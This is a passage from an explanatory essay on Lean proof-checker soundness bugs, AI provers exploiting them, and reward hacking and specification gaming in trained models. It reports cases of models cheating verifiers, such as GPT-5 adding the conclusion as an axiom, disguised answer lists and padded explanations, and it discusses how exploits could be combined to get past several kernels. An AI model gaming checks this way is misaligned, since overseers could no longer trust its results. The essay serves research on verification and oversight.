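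The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* notes that all three routes need deliberately constructed input. They therefore matter much more to someone who checks proofs from strangers than to a mathematician who checks her own. The table below shows how the independent checkers handled these three bugs and the Collatz bug.

| Bug in the official kernel | Independent checkers |
|---|---|
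| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | Current nanoda rejects the proof; week-old nanoda accepted it; lean4lean had the same bug |
| Answers that depended on earlier questions | Nanoda rejects both exploits |
| Unrecognized propositions | Nanoda accepted the false proof; the developers believe lean4lean does not have the bug |
| Counter overflow | Nanoda unaffected, because it does not run on Lean's runtime software |

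A September case did not depend on a kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a flaw that the security company found while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The flaw was in a Lean function that extracts a piece of a text. When given a position far beyond the end of the text, the function returned an empty piece according to its logical definition, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Because `native_decide` lets a proof rely on compiled code, the two results could be combined to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from that contradiction, and Lean's editor showed the check marks of a correct proof.

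The axiom list of this false proof contains an extra entry for the compiled computation, so comparator would reject it under its usual three permitted axioms. A contest can reasonably ban such computations, but a ban is more limiting in software verification, because some of Lean's tools for reasoning about machine arithmetic depend on them. The Lean Language Reference describes honest uses of those tools as generally trustworthy. Independent checkers can't verify the computations because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

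### Is a second checker enough?

Lean's developers encourage people to write more kernels because, as slides from Lean (2026) put it, "Disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone". According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers, rechecking Mathlib takes about 34 minutes of processor time with the official kernel, 16 with nanoda and 40 with lean4lean, so running all three takes only an hour and a half. If a proof has to pass every checker, adding another can only reduce the number of false proofs that get through, even if it is worse than the first.

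How much a second kernel helps depends on where the false proofs come from. Suppose an honest prover makes random mistakes, and one kernel accepts a flawed proof with probability p. If a second kernel errs independently with probability q, both accept the proof with probability p × q. The table uses an invented error rate of 1 in 1,000 for every kernel.

| Source of the false proof | One kernel | Two kernels | Three kernels |
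|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, with independent errors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Accident, where a tenth of the errors are common to all kernels | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| A prover that can exploit a flaw in each kernel with a single proof | every time | every time | every time |

If kernels fail independently, their error probabilities multiply, so adding a second kernel that wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand makes accidental acceptance a thousand times rarer. Errors that the kernels share set a minimum failure rate that adding more kernels can't reduce. A prover that has a suitable flaw to exploit in each kernel can get a false theorem accepted every time, however rare accidental failures are.

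If such a prover has a one in two chance of finding a usable flaw in any given kernel, and can always combine the flaws it finds, its chance of success is 1/2 against one kernel, 1/4 against two and 1/8 against three. The second kernel, which made accidents a thousand times rarer, only halves this prover's chances. The prover also needs to succeed only once, because it can then reuse the proof of False for every later claim until someone repairs one of the kernels.

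However, an entrant can't simply put exploits for the official kernel and nanoda in the same file, because each checker would reject the part aimed at the other. Kumar's proof worked because the official kernel's bug made it ignore whatever stood in a certain place, so that place could hold an expression chosen to get past nanoda. Two bugs that each require a particular expression in the same place might be impossible to combine. The probabilities of 1/4 and 1/8 are therefore too pessimistic for some pairs of bugs, but the Collatz case shows that a combined attack can work.

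The kernels are not fully independent either. Nanoda accepted one of the OpenAI proofs because it contained the same mistake about propositions, and lean4lean inherited the Collatz bug with the code it copied. In the Arena's results from late November 2026, which cover 36 checkers and 97 invalid proofs, nine checkers accept at least one invalid proof. Six of them accept the same one, although those six are written in five programming languages. Judging by their names, some of the six are variants of one another. Using a different language protects against memory errors and compiler bugs, but programmers who work from the same description of Lean's logic can still overlook the same case.

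Comparator's documentation states the condition for safety in two ways, and the Collatz proof reveals a problem with each. On Reservoir, the condition with nanoda switched on is that "The lean or the nanoda kernel" is correct. In the last week of July, both kernels were incorrect for anyone with a slightly outdated nanoda. In the Lean Language Reference, the condition is that no implementation bug affects all the checkers at once. No single bug affected both checkers, yet the proof passed. Users need to assume that no single proof can exploit a bug in each checker they run, even if the bugs differ, which is harder to establish than the absence of a common bug.

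Even so, the record supports using several kernels. For each of the four bugs in the first table, the current version of nanoda or (if the developers are right about it) lean4lean would have rejected the false proofs that people actually built. Nobody has reported a false proof that passes the current versions of all three kernels. By late November, all three also rejected every invalid proof in the Arena's collection, but this mainly shows that their authors have fixed the known flaws, whereas an attacker would look for an unknown one.

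It matters whether a contest's kernels are current. One benchmark on Reservoir fixes its checking tools to exact versions, which makes scores reproducible and stops anyone from quietly replacing a tool. But if a contest does the same with its kernels, provers can exploit any flaw that becomes public afterwards until the organizers update them, and can learn exactly what to try from a published bug report.

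### The warning and the developers' reply

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, which appeared early in 2026, months before the Collatz case, warns against treating formal proof as a cure for unreliable AI output. It argues that proof assistants were not built to resist an adversary, and that an AI that benefits from a false proof is one. Besides kernel bugs, it describes several routes to a misleading proof, including a feature of the proof assistant ACL2 that lets a user take responsibility for soundness and then prove 1 + 1 = 3. The essay concedes that it has no example of an obscure proof of False misleading anyone, but it expects the risk to grow as provers improve and have more to gain. It was written by people who work on formal proof, and it recommends continuing that work with hardened kernels and better ways to find out what users want to specify.

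One reader replied that proof assistants come much closer to resisting adversaries than other systems do. The reader thought Lean's weakness came from a lack of effort rather than any basic difficulty, and said its kernel had no known holes. The last claim was soon out of date, but the point about effort has held up better, since most of the bugs were ordinary programming errors. According to the postmortem on the Collatz bug, it was a mistake in the implementation, not a gap in the theory behind Lean.

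After the Collatz case, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, wrote of such reports, "This is going to keep happening", in a comment that Brossard quotes, and added that AIs are very good at exploiting such bugs. The developers have responded with quick repairs, comparator and more kernels. Comparator now has a `--paranoid` setting that runs several independently written kernels, and Lean comes with four besides the official one, including two that are formally verified. The developers have also added checks inside the kernel, which now verifies, for example, the rules it generates for inductive types, so that a single mistake no longer leads directly to a proof of False.

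Repairs were fast once somebody reported a bug. The Collatz fix took an hour, and the memory error behind Trail of Bits' Fermat proof took about three hours to fix, although the mismatch between the two definitions took five days. But Kumar's proof had been public for three days before anyone reported the bug, and the bug itself was older. The bug was also easier to catch because a short refutation of a famous conjecture invites suspicion, which a proof that some grid settings are safe would not.

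It is also unclear how often provers find kernel bugs without being asked to. Kumar knew his proof was a trick. According to a comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post, he used it to draw attention to his company, whose product relies on a verified checker. The developers say OpenAI found its bugs through adversarial testing. Max, one of the post's two authors, wonders whether some of these bugs first appeared when a model cheated during training, but he offers no evidence.

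In the post, Max bets his co-author Thomas $256 that, within a year, someone will publish an AI-written Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator but is flawed, and that at least two experienced Lean programmers will need 48 hours or more to expose the flaw. The flaw may be in the statement or in Lean itself. Max argues that companies are training models using Lean to check their proofs, that such training regularly produces cheating, and that nobody can guarantee the security of a complicated system.

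Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, agrees that models will cheat and that more soundness bugs will appear, but he bets that experts will notice. Comparator reduces a submission to a plain text file that can't run code, and investigators can load that file into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways. He thinks it would be hard for an exploit to look normal in all of them. For example, when someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz proof back out as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. He worries more about a small exploit inside an enormous proof. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Trail of Bits was parodying, has 13 million lines. Thomas also concedes that he has given little thought to mistakes in the trusted statement, and one of those would be enough for Max to win under the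 terms of the bet.

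## Do stronger optimizers find more loopholes?

A contest counts only the attempts that the checker accepts, and this selection can make a very rare error by the checker common among the results. Let p be the probability that an attempt is a genuine proof, and let q be the probability that it is a false proof that the checker accepts. The genuine share of accepted proofs is then

p / (p + q).

Suppose a prover finds a genuine proof once in a hundred attempts and gets a false one accepted once in a million, so p = 0.01 and q = 0.000001. Then 99.99 per cent of the accepted proofs are genuine. If the same prover tries to prove a false statement, and Lean's logic is consistent, no genuine proof exists. So p = 0 and every accepted proof is false, even though the checker is as reliable as before.

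When the target is false, more attempts make the checker more likely to accept a false proof. If each attempt independently has probability q of being accepted, the chance of at least one false acceptance in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At q = 0.000001, a million attempts give a 63 per cent chance. Aleph's 37,061 checker calls on a single Putnam problem would give a 3.6 per cent chance at the same q, if each call were a complete attempt.

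Very hard problems lie in between. If p is also one in a million, half of the accepted proofs are false. The prover has already solved the easy problems, so extra attempts help mostly on very hard ones, and a larger proportion of the points they add should come from false proofs. The PutnamBench audit by Vamshi and Yang partly fits this prediction. When they raised whole-proof sampling from 32 to 128 attempts, the genuine share of accepted proofs fell from 69 to 56 per cent. With tree search it fell only from 59 to 57 per cent, and all these percentages come from small counts.

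*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) made the same argument about programs that have to pass unit tests. Drawing more samples can't lower the chance that an accepted program is wrong, so it can't raise accuracy above a certain ceiling, however much computing power is used. On two benchmarks of short programs, weaker models had higher false-positive rates. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed the link between a model's accuracy and its false positives on three benchmarks.

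### Training on the verdict

Reinforcement learning can make q itself grow, because it makes accepted attempts more likely whether or not they are genuine. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds that an attempt is accepted. On a false target, a q of one in a million passes one half after 20 rounds and reaches 99.9 per cent after 30. On a true target with p = 0.01, genuine and false proofs become more likely by the same factor, so genuine proofs remain 10,000 times as likely as false ones.

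That ratio holds only if the prover trains on one problem. A proof usually solves one problem, while a trick like those in the LongCat run may work on thousands. Training then reinforces the trick on all of them, including those the prover has no realistic chance of proving without it.

The growth can't start until the prover happens to produce the trick. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it (q = 0.000001), a training run with 640,000 attempts has a 47 per cent chance of producing it at least once. The trick must also work again when the prover repeats it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training as natural selection among recurring ways of answering a question. In its model, random mistakes by the verifier mainly slow learning down, and training still improves the AI as long as the verifier accepts a larger fraction of right answers than of wrong ones.

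Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that the error rate matters less than whether the model can find an error and repeat it. In one study they cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, and the model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested errors the model could trigger. According to Gupta and Joshi, its verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6 per cent instead of 85.6. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* attributes the worst outcomes to triggers that are easy to learn and conflict with the real task.

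A proof checker's errors are mostly repeatable. Lean is deterministic, so a file that passes once will normally pass again. A very low error rate on ordinary proofs therefore offers little protection during training.

Some repeatable errors still do no visible harm. In a training run on programming problems that Gupta and Joshi describe, inadequate tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems was unaffected and false acceptances didn't grow over 800 steps. In another experiment, eight models could overwrite the tests that scored them, but only two learned to do so without first seeing examples. The survey's evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

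Ammanamanchi and colleagues go further and predict that "RL-trained provers will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". The contest record doesn't support so broad a claim. The two provers in which Vamshi and Yang found no hidden gaps were also trained with reinforcement learning, using verdicts from a proof assistant.

### More training and longer reasoning

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested whether this kind of training makes models game tasks they haven't seen before. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers don't want. In one, the model has to write a program that passes a list of tests, one of which requires a wrong answer. In another, it has to complete several tasks from files, but one file is empty, and the scoring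 script checks only that each answer exists and has the right format.

The researchers compared four open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four gamed more often afterwards, with relative increases from 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a stronger tendency to game, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the complicated settings to game them. One of the later models had also received another form of training, so reinforcement learning may not account for its whole increase.

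Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. Two Claude models gamed at least as much with reasoning switched off as at any other level.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect of reasoning effort on a single type of task. The model receives descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and has to find a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak verifier checks only that the answer gives each train the right direction, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, for example by saying that a train goes east if it contains any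 of several cars identified by name.

To detect such lists, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails. The table gives results for the hardest 250 tasks. The counts of real rules are approximate because the paper reports them as rounded percentages.

| Model | Real rules | Lists that passed | Genuine share |
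|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 58 | 18 | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 110 | 59 | 65% |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 184 | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 125 | 1 | 99% |

More reasoning helped GPT-5 mini find more real rules, but the number of lists grew faster. Over all 1,000 tasks, it produced 0 lists at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-5, the largest of the three models, produced four lists in total, while GPT-5 nano, the smallest, produced 368. Increasing a model's reasoning and increasing its size are therefore different kinds of optimization, and here they had opposite effects on the share of answers that were real rules.

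Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to training with automatic verifiers, because models without such training produced none. The comparison is weakened by their having to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and by two OLMo 3 models that had this training but also produced no lists. A longer-trained version, OLMo 3.1, produced 13.

Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model identically except that one received rewards from the weak verifier and the other from the check with renamed objects. In the first run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The weak verifier's score then kept rising while the stricter check's score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

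The renaming test catches one kind of cheating. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task whose true score a program can compute exactly. The model has to explain an access policy's decision to allow or block an action by citing the features that mattered. There are ten features and 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all and find which features each decision depends on. The true score rewards explanations that cite the relevant features and leave out the others.

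The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with deliberately flawed verifiers while recording the true score. One verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing more features never lowers the score under that test, so the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation cited eight features where three were enough. After 150 steps, the flawed verifier's score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

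Random errors could lower the true score just as much. When the verifier misread each feature with a probability of 30 per cent, the true score ended at 0.641, slightly below the padding model's. But the noisy verifier itself gave a score of only 0.456 at the end of training, so a developer would have noticed that something was wrong, whereas the padding model looked nearly perfect. Not every suspect verifier caused trouble. A language model used as a judge scored explanations too generously at the start, and the researchers informally expected the trained model to exploit it, but the true score reached 0.865.

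The researchers repeated the padding experiment ten times with different software, two base models and various training settings. Training with the flawed verifier produced a lower true score than exact training every time, and in seven runs the drop exceeded two standard errors. But the drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, against 0.218 in the original setup, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure for small models on this task, but its size is uncertain. The paper also assumes that verifiers in mathematics are exact, which is not always true of the proof checkers described above.

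### When models reported failure

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave two models an easy way to cheat in Lean and found that they rarely used it. Each of the 303 logic problems had a few premises and a conclusion in English. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, had to translate the premises into axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove the theorem or its negation. They could also answer that the conclusion was uncertain. Since the models wrote the axioms themselves, they could have made any conclusion provable by adding it as an axiom.

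When the models could choose their answer, 94 to 98 per cent of their "true" and "false" verdicts were correct. The researchers then told them which verdict to prove, running every problem once as true and once as false. If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation allows a proof in at most one direction. The models reported failure in 40 to 76 per cent of these runs, including those in a variant whose prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. On the 203 problems from one dataset, the number with proofs in both directions fell to between zero and four for each model in each condition after the researchers removed eight problems with data errors. On the other 100 problems, it was between 3 and 11, partly because some questions were ambiguous.

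An automated judge examined 124 wrong verdicts and found that 95 were based on a faithful translation. The hint raised the share of wrong verdicts that involved an unfaithful translation from 16 to 35 per cent, but these percentages represent only 12 and 17 cases. The judge also missed some mistranslations, such as DeepSeek-R1's translation of "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

The results changed when the researchers split the work into two stages. In the first, the model translated the problem and left the proof blank. In the second, it received the translation with instructions to complete the proof without changing the axioms. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 cases the judge classified, 59 added the conclusion itself as an axiom and another 12 introduced a contradiction. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not others, it needed more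 attempts in the runs where it added them, which suggests that it did so after failing to find a proof without them.

DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it sometimes made the proof easy by mistranslating a premise in the first stage. One problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that the theorem would be trivial if the premise already stated the conclusion, and then translated the premise that way. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", so it didn't claim to have proved the conclusion.

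A program can catch GPT-5's additions by comparing the axioms before and after the second stage, much as comparator does for contest entries, but it can't catch a premise that was wrong from the start. Kim and colleagues point out that guaranteed-safe AI would have the same gap wherever a model writes the formal specification, because the proof can be valid even if the translation is wrong.

In a project to formalize statistical learning theory in Lean, three of the target statements were false, and several rounds of AI review had missed the mistakes. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports that the AI agent never forced a proof through. It kept marking these proofs as unfinished and proposing larger and larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples to the statements. Here p was 0, and the agent produced no false acceptances in the attempts it made.

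### What separates the cases

Kim and colleagues let their models revise a rejected proof a couple of times but didn't train them on Lean's verdicts. In the LongCat run and the experiments with trains and access policies, by contrast, every successful trick made the next one more likely. But a model's past training doesn't fully explain when it games. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were both trained with reinforcement learning, and both gamed some of the eight settings in the evaluation suite, yet they mostly reported failure on the logic problems.

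Gaming often occurs when the target is impossible. An honest program can't pass a wrong test, and GPT-5 tended to invent axioms after failing to find a proof. In the second stage of that experiment, the model might have been told to prove a theorem that didn't follow from its axioms. A gatekeeper could also require a proof of something false. If customer demand on the example grid could shift the frequency by 0.25 hertz in one step, no value of a would keep every deviation within 0.2 hertz. Under a model that includes these shifts, any certificate the verifier accepted would be false. Proponents rely on soundness to make q equal to 0, in which case the number of proposals the AI tried wouldn't matter.

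Letting a model admit failure can also reduce gaming. In the setting with the empty file, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip a task they couldn't do. Gaming fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, which still gamed 7 per cent of the time. A similar option worked less well in the programming settings, and for some models it didn't help at all. Telling models not to use a specific exploit usually reduced gaming, but a developer would have to know the exploit in advance. General appeals are less reliable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR in which a model gamed a task 80 per cent of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 per cent, and asking the model to use only the methods the task's designer intended raised it to 95 per cent.

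The effect of capability is harder to determine because a stronger model is better at both honest work and cheating. Some exploits are beyond weak models. In a coding environment described in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters gamed 8 per cent of the time after training, while three base models with 7 to 8 billion did so 45 to 50 per cent of the time. Arunkumar and colleagues found that one base model clearly learned padding only after they gave it more preliminary training on the task. DeepSeek's prover exploited hidden gaps on PutnamBench but got no proof accepted that way on two physics benchmarks. Vamshi and Yang suggest it didn't know enough formal physics to write the surrounding code.

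But a stronger model also has less need to cheat. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents tests they could see and also scored them on tests they couldn't. Almost all did well on the visible tests, and the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. Rogero cites two comparisons with the opposite result, in which more capable models generally gamed more, though GPT models were the exception in one and Claude models in the other. METR also found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested.

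Task difficulty may explain some of this disagreement. GPT-5 solved half of the hardest train problems honestly and listed the answers to only one, while GPT-5 nano solved 3 per cent and listed the answers to most of the rest. Helff and colleagues counted 498 such lists across all models, and 458 came from the harder half of the tasks. Rogero notes that models which don't game a standard task may start gaming again when it becomes harder. A stronger prover may therefore game today's benchmark less and still look for loopholes when someone asks it to prove a safety claim at the limit of its ability.

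## Can a safety specification be gamed like a theorem statement?

A safety specification that permits something people would not accept has the same flaw as a contest statement that requires too little. In the notation used for the power grid, the inclusion φ ⊆ G then fails, and even a sound verifier will let a harmful action through. How likely this is depends on who writes φ and what they base it on.

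### Where safety specifications come from

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible sources from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if it worked. The grid examples in the last column are illustrations that don't come from their paper.

| Level | Specification | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The AI changes settings freely |
| 1 | Human judges rely on intuition | Operators look at each plan and vote |
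| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | "Run the grid safely" |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize | No line carries more than its limit |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks to recognize human concepts | Never cut off a building that a network classifies as a hospital |
| 5 | Parts written by AI, all of them audited by people | AI drafts rules for each substation and engineers check them |
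| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety properties | A full formal account of an acceptable power supply |
| 7 | Everything people might want in every context | The same, with every side effect on society |

Engineers already routinely write Level 3 specifications, such as one requiring a drone to stay inside a safe region. Specifications for open-ended settings are harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on so many facts that a formal specification would need a very detailed world model. Developers could forbid only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. "Harm" is also vague, so people will disagree about some cases however much they know.

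Developers can also try to learn the specification from data about people's preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that most such data, even in unlimited quantities, fits many different reward functions, and that the learned specification is usually hard to interpret. A measurable proxy for harm may track it well in normal conditions but stop doing so once an AI optimizes for the proxy. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI is good at optimizing or planning, which is awkward because the scheme is meant to control such AIs.

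Two of the paper's suggestions make the task easier. One is to write a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and accept that it will forbid some harmless things. The other is to specify the whole system instead of its parts. For example, engineers can formally specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally specify what it means for the car's software to recognize one correctly.

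### Why "safe" is harder to formalize than a Putnam problem

A Putnam problem is written in English before anyone formalizes it, and mathematicians rarely disagree about what it means. They can therefore compare the formal version with the English one, count the mismatches and correct them permanently.

Program specifications are already harder to check than theorem statements. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number gone. Both readings are reasonable, and a specification can formalize either one flawlessly and still not match what the user meant. But asking the user which one they meant is enough to settle it.

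Nobody can settle the meaning of "safe" that way, because the many people who use the word disagree about it. For example, people who understand the engineering perfectly can disagree about whether a grid operator should black out one town to protect a transformer that serves a whole region, and the answer may change when a hospital opens in the town. People would have to choose between such answers through the collective deliberation that Dalrymple and colleagues call for, whereas contest organizers need no comparable process.

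### Forbidden states on the grid

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers this objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She first replies that engineers needn't formalize human preferences as a whole. They can specify which states a particular system must not enter, and write the performance requirements separately. Control engineers call this a reach-avoid problem, in which a system has to reach a goal without passing through a forbidden region. Ammann thinks the approach suits electrical grids, but not chatbots.

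Suppose a town needs 120 megawatts (MW). One transmission line supplies it, and the line overheats above 100 MW. A local power plant can add up to 30 MW. Power over the line costs £50 per megawatt-hour, and local power costs £150. To prevent overload, the engineers write a specification that the line's load must never exceed 100 MW.

| Plan | Line | Local plant | Town receives | Cost per hour | Permitted? |
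|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | 120 MW | 0 | 120 MW | £6,000 | No |
| Intended plan | 100 MW | 20 MW | 120 MW | £8,000 | Yes |
| Partial cut | 100 MW | 0 | 100 MW | £5,000 | Yes |
| Blackout | 0 | 0 | 0 | £0 | Yes |

The specification does what the engineers wrote it to do, but it also permits a blackout. An AI that looks for the cheapest permitted plan will choose the blackout. An AI trained only to get its certificates accepted could choose it too, even if cost played no part in its training, because 0 ≤ 100 is about the easiest theorem to prove. A working plan for a real network would require a proof about thousands of lines at once. The LongCat model's tricks likewise offered an easier way to get a proof accepted.

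The obvious fix is to require that the town receive all 120 MW, which makes the intended plan the cheapest one permitted. But if the local plant breaks down, no plan can meet both requirements, so the gatekeeper rejects every plan when the operators most need one.

A better repair permits cuts only when there is a real shortage. If c is the available local capacity in MW, the town must receive at least the smaller of 120 MW and 100 + c MW. But if the AI also schedules the plant's maintenance, it can take the plant offline, which makes c equal to 0, and save £3,000 an hour by cutting off 20 MW of customers. The rule also doesn't specify which customers lose power, and the hospital may be among them. The engineers can stop the AI from scheduling maintenance and write a list of priorities. But that list would formally state whose electricity matters most, and specifying forbidden states was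 supposed to avoid the need to formalize that kind of human preference.

Ammann's reply therefore holds for overload, where physics sets the limit. It is weaker for the blackout, which is both a safety failure and a performance failure. Each repair also turned a simple limit into a harder problem with more terms to define, and an optimizer could exploit some of the definitions.

### Scores and constraints

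Joar Skalse, one of the two lead authors of the 2024 paper, had earlier worked out when a substitute goal is safe to optimize. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward with a proxy, the imperfect reward that an AI actually maximizes. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total rewards that a policy π earns under the two. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

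J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that one reward prefers π′ and the other prefers π.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom gives a proxy that isn't hackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one, even though it gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen.

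That second proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60 per cent of the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 50 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores the first higher, at 0.6 against 0.5, but the owner prefers the second, at 1.5 against 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the AI can choose among all random policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or be useless because one of the two rewards is constant. The argument is short when policies may depend on the past. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both, and mix them by following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. For any policy π, there are values α and β such that π is as good as the mixture with λ = α under the first reward and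 the mixture with λ = β under the second. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have α = β for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, which excludes a degenerate case where the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. Visit counts record how often a policy takes each action in each state. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking, and they list constrained reinforcement learning as one alternative to maximizing a reward.

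The theorem may not apply to a gatekeeper, because its proof compares average rewards, which change gradually as a policy changes, whereas a gatekeeper only approves or rejects. Suppose the grid's operators accept frequency deviations of up to 0.2 hertz and φ permits only 0.1. The two standards differ, but no AI can use φ to get an unacceptable deviation approved. A constraint can therefore be safe because it is too strict, which the theorem rules out for a score.

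The definition of hackability also misses what matters most for a constraint, which is whether it rules out harmful plans. If acceptance scores 1 and rejection scores 0, the rule against overload gives the intended plan and the blackout the same score, and the definition doesn't count a tie as hacking. But as in the robot's kitchen example, the AI still has to pick one of the permitted plans, and if it picks by cost, the town loses power.

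Dalrymple and colleagues add in a footnote that it should be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely, in order to relieve optimization pressure. A plan that meets the limit gains nothing by going further below it. This removes the pressure on φ itself, but any score the AI uses to choose among permitted plans brings the pressure back.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this combination. A system draws N outputs at random, discards those that a safety filter rejects and returns the highest-scoring one left. If 1 per cent of outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe output, the chance that the system returns an unsafe one is at least 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63 per cent for N = 100 and 99 per cent for N = 500. Plans that cause blackouts fit this description, since every working plan costs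 more. Wachi and colleagues studied learned filters, but the calculation needs only a set of accepted outputs and a score, so it also applies when a sound verifier checks outputs against a formal specification with a gap. They show that choosing less greedily among accepted outputs can limit how much the risk grows with N, though it doesn't remove the unsafe outputs.

The reverse mistake, a sound specification with a badly chosen reward, is milder. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every constraint and still game such a reward. If φ permits only acceptable outcomes, the operators get a poor but acceptable plan. This requires φ ⊆ G, and the surest way to achieve that is to write a φ that permits very little.

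### Predicting harm or checking a list

DNA synthesizers illustrate what a specification that permits very little would involve. Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed-safe AI, wrote that nobody should expect provably safe DNA synthesizers. In Ammann's summary, Dickson held that the only way to predict a virus's virulence is to simulate an entire human body at the molecular level.

Ammann replies that a guarantee needs much less. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to model whether any protein the virus encodes can interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. Each simulation would cover a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test is conservative and would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Ammann admits that the larger defence system she builds on this idea is beyond current capabilities. The test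 deals only with viral infection, so it would be just one clause in a specification of harmless DNA.

Steve Omohundro, who had proposed the synthesizers with Max Tegmark, gave a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. He said that a biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and a gatekeeper would prevent an AI from synthesizing anything else. They had never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe, he said. Dickson's objection doesn't apply to this proposal, because checking a list requires no biology.

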